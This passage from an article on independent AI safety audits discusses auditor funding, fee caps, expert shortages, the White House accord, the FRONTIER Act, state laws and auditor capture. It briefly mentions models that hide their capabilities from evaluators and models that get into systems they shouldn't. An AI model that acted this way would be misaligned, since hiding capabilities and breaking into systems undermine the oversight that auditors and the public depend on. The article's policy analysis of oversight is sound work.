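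Insurers have a better reason to want an honest audit, because they pay if something goes wrong. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. But unlike a boiler explosion, a single flaw in an AI model could harm thousands of customers at once. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers will need clear liability laws to play the same role for AI. Even then, an insurer has little reason to pay for checks on harms it doesn't cover.

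Philanthropy lets evaluators like METR work without fees from AI companies, but Koivula and Tlaie call it too unpredictable and small to support the whole field. Donors can also have their own interests. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AEF-1 standard for not requiring evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

### Why a cap on fees is hard to meet

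Financial auditors often work under a rule that no client should regularly provide more than 10% or 15% of their firm's fees. This makes it easier for them to criticise a client, because the firm can survive losing it.

Suppose an AI auditor has five clients that each pay $1 million a year. Each client provides 20% of its income, which breaks both versions of the rule. If the auditor earns another *I* million dollars elsewhere, each client's share falls to 1/(5 + *I*).

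| Cap | Other income needed with five clients | Equal clients needed with no other income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | 10 |
| 15% | $1.67 million | 7 |

There may be too few frontier companies to provide those clients. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and an auditor who worked equally for all six would still get 16.7% of its fees from each. If an auditor with five equal clients lost one, it would lose a fifth of its income and get 25% of the rest from each remaining client.

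A nonprofit could meet the 10% cap by raising half of its income from donors. A large consulting or accounting firm would meet it easily, because it has thousands of other clients. But Arthur Andersen would have met the cap too. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The partners who ran the Enron audit depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A rule for AI auditors should therefore also cover how much of the lead auditor's pay and career depends on one client.

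A cap on fees also wouldn't limit other kinds of dependence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it would meet any cap, but it still depends on them for access and free tokens.

### Not enough people

To check one company's release gate, an audit team might need a security engineer to run hacking tests, a biologist to judge answers about pathogens, and a machine learning researcher to notice if the model is hiding what it can do. It also needs someone who can read committee records and interview managers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each have part of this expertise and that neither can automatically assess everything. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but the point seems right.

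The field has a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI. Current staff numbers for most of them are hard to find. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and now has six people at Anthropic alone. The $71 million in commitments METR announced in August would pay for about 150 years of one person's work at AVERI's planned rate.

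Giving each of the six companies in the accord a team as large as METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people, and METR's team is not auditing all of Anthropic.

AI companies compete for the same people. Bak-Coleman notes that METR's study of research speed at Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks. But on AEF-1's checklist, METR would only have to say whether its evaluators currently work for the company or its direct competitors, so it could still answer "no".

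Experts who have left a company may still hold its shares, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they often can't sell them for some time. If an auditor held $2 million of shares from an old job, a critical report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost them $100,000. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That is a sensible rule, but it excludes some of the people who know the systems best. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

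Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. A biologist could qualify to test for biological risks without qualifying to lead an audit. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditors, but it wouldn't create more of them, and a slow or expensive process could keep newcomers out.

Subcontracting makes better use of the available experts. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, a lead auditor could hire specialists but would remain responsible for the whole assessment, and the specialists would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. But if several auditors hire the same few biologists, those biologists' mistakes will appear in all of their audits.

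Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate AI too. Academics who understand machine learning or biology would need training in audit methods and practice on real systems. A university salary would make them less dependent on any one client. But teaching can make it hard to take on an audit at ten days' notice, so academics may be more useful for planned reviews than for tests just before a release.

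### What makes companies buy audits?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations would correct the imbalance of power between companies and evaluators. As of December 2026, most of the pressure on companies to be evaluated is still not legally binding.

The White House accord of 29 September asks companies to monitor their models, set up an internal oversight team, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, which Desai considers its main gap.

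On 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have no deadline for the audits themselves. They have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so a company could choose its auditor before deciding what standard the auditor will check.

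The FRONTIER Act would require every developer of frontier models with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. This would make it somewhat harder for a company to pass its audit by promising very little in its framework.

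The bill's sponsors introduced it in July 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September one sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a House vote in December. The bill would override closely related state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

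Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions. This objection is somewhat persuasive while auditors lack common standards, but less so when the auditor only checks whether a company kept its written promises.

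New York's RAISE Act requires one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't make them hire any.

Koivula and Tlaie say the EU's Code of Practice requires independent assessments in certain situations. Companies choose whether to sign the code, so NPR can also be right in saying that the EU only recommends these assessments.

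Buyers could also create demand. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for areas like health and defence. Large businesses could do the same. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage suggests that insurers could require an independent evaluation before covering a business that relies heavily on AI, and he expects them to act quickly. But so far, some insurers have been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests soon, so that companies know what their insurance covers.

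The AICPA, the main US accountants' body, and AIUC, the AI insurance company that helped fund AVERI, already offer a combined examination of a company's security controls and its AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Desai welcomes it. It could suit a business buying an AI agent, but it is not a frontier AI audit.

| Source of demand | Outside audit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Encouraged | Six companies have promised one |
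| FRONTIER Act | Required every year | Proposed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Required once | Law |
| California SB 53 | Absent | Law, with disclosure only |
| EU Code of Practice | Required in some cases | Applies to companies that sign |
| Government procurement | Absent as a general rule | Proposed |
| Insurance | Encouraged | Some products, no general requirement |

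### Can auditors stay independent?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology co-wrote a September 2026 paper that warns of *capture*, in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. According to Broadband Breakfast, the paper's other concerns include too much attention to catastrophes and "regulatory moats" that protect large companies from competition.

Evaluators' ties to AI companies are not only financial. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation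 ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top companies.

None of this proves that a finding was wrong, and METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has an incentive to soften its criticism, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't remove it.

Some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1 would be easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could do the same. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, which is working with OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from working with OpenAI on that basis. The public announcements don't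 show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Banning everyone with a recent tie to an AI company would leave too few auditors. US heart associations let members of their medical guideline panels who have ties to a relevant company join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. In an AI audit, a former employee could likewise explain how the company's systems work, while someone without such ties decides the audit's conclusion.

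Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect accounting firms and punish those that do poor work. The AI version would be a nonprofit. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

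Such a body could catch an auditor who skipped tests or ignored evidence, because its inspectors could read the files and repeat some of the work. It would be less useful for catching errors that come from assumptions the inspectors and auditor share, since they would probably come from the same small field. The inspectors would also have as much trouble as the auditor finding out what the company held back.

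The FRONTIER Act would give this job to an official at the Commerce Department, who could revoke a verifier's licence or order a new assessment to check its findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers are independent. Fathom (2026) supports the bill because verifiers could compete to improve their methods and would lose their licences if their work proved unreliable.

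But each company would still hire and pay its own verifier. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of an annual compliance audit, yet a company could still look for a more lenient verifier the following year, as banks did with credit ratings before 2008. Losing a licence is also a weak threat if poor work comes to light only after a disaster, since a careless verifier could work for years before one happens. Regular inspections of verifiers would work better.

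The bill also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This could persuade more organisations to enter a risky new business, but it leaves punishing careless work mostly to the licensing official.

### Would audits shut out smaller companies?

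OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and critics can reasonably ask whether large companies like rules that their competitors can't afford. The bill's revenue and spending thresholds are a fairly good answer. A company that only just meets the spending threshold spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI development, so even a $600,000 audit would cost less than 0.2% of that amount.

Demand from buyers and insurers has no such threshold. A start-up that wants to sell an AI system to a hospital might need an expensive audit before earning anything from the sale. Desai wants requirements to match the risk so that smaller firms can take part. For example, a buyer could ask a start-up that uses someone else's model to have only its own software audited, and rely on the model developer's audit for the rest. That would work only if the developer's published report were detailed enough.

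### What about everyday harms?

The FRONTIER Act covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they shouldn't. A hiring tool that rejected thousands of applicants because of their race would fall outside both. The Center for Democracy & Technology is right that audits limited to catastrophes could miss harms to civil rights.

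Brundage and colleagues' wider proposal includes some everyday harms, such as encouragement of self-harm. Other laws deal with discrimination, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024 on AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, housing and credit. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws in place, along with state rules on how businesses use AI.

This answers only part of the criticism, because a law against discrimination doesn't require frontier auditors to look for it. Checking for discrimination in every audit would cost more, but it needn't take experts away from catastrophic risks. Checking requires people who can analyse how a system treated real applicants, and many of them already audit ordinary algorithms.

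### Who can force a company to fix a problem?

Bogen mainly objects that an auditor can find a serious problem but have no power to make the company fix it. The FRONTIER Act would add some pressure. When a verifier recommended a fix, the company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. The company would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

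A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and a company that broke such an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation.

Most problems are less urgent than that. Suppose a verifier saw no immediate danger but found that a company's monitoring missed a third of its AI agents. The company would have to respond, and it could face fines for refusing access or hiding important facts. The bill doesn't set a fine for rejecting the recommended fix, although later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is close. Without them, the bill would answer Bogen's objection well in an emergency but only partly otherwise.

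The accord leaves it to the companies to fix the problems an auditor finds. Each company's independent board committee is supposed to make sure that staff do so, but the companies have said only that they aim for these committees to meet by 31 January 2027.
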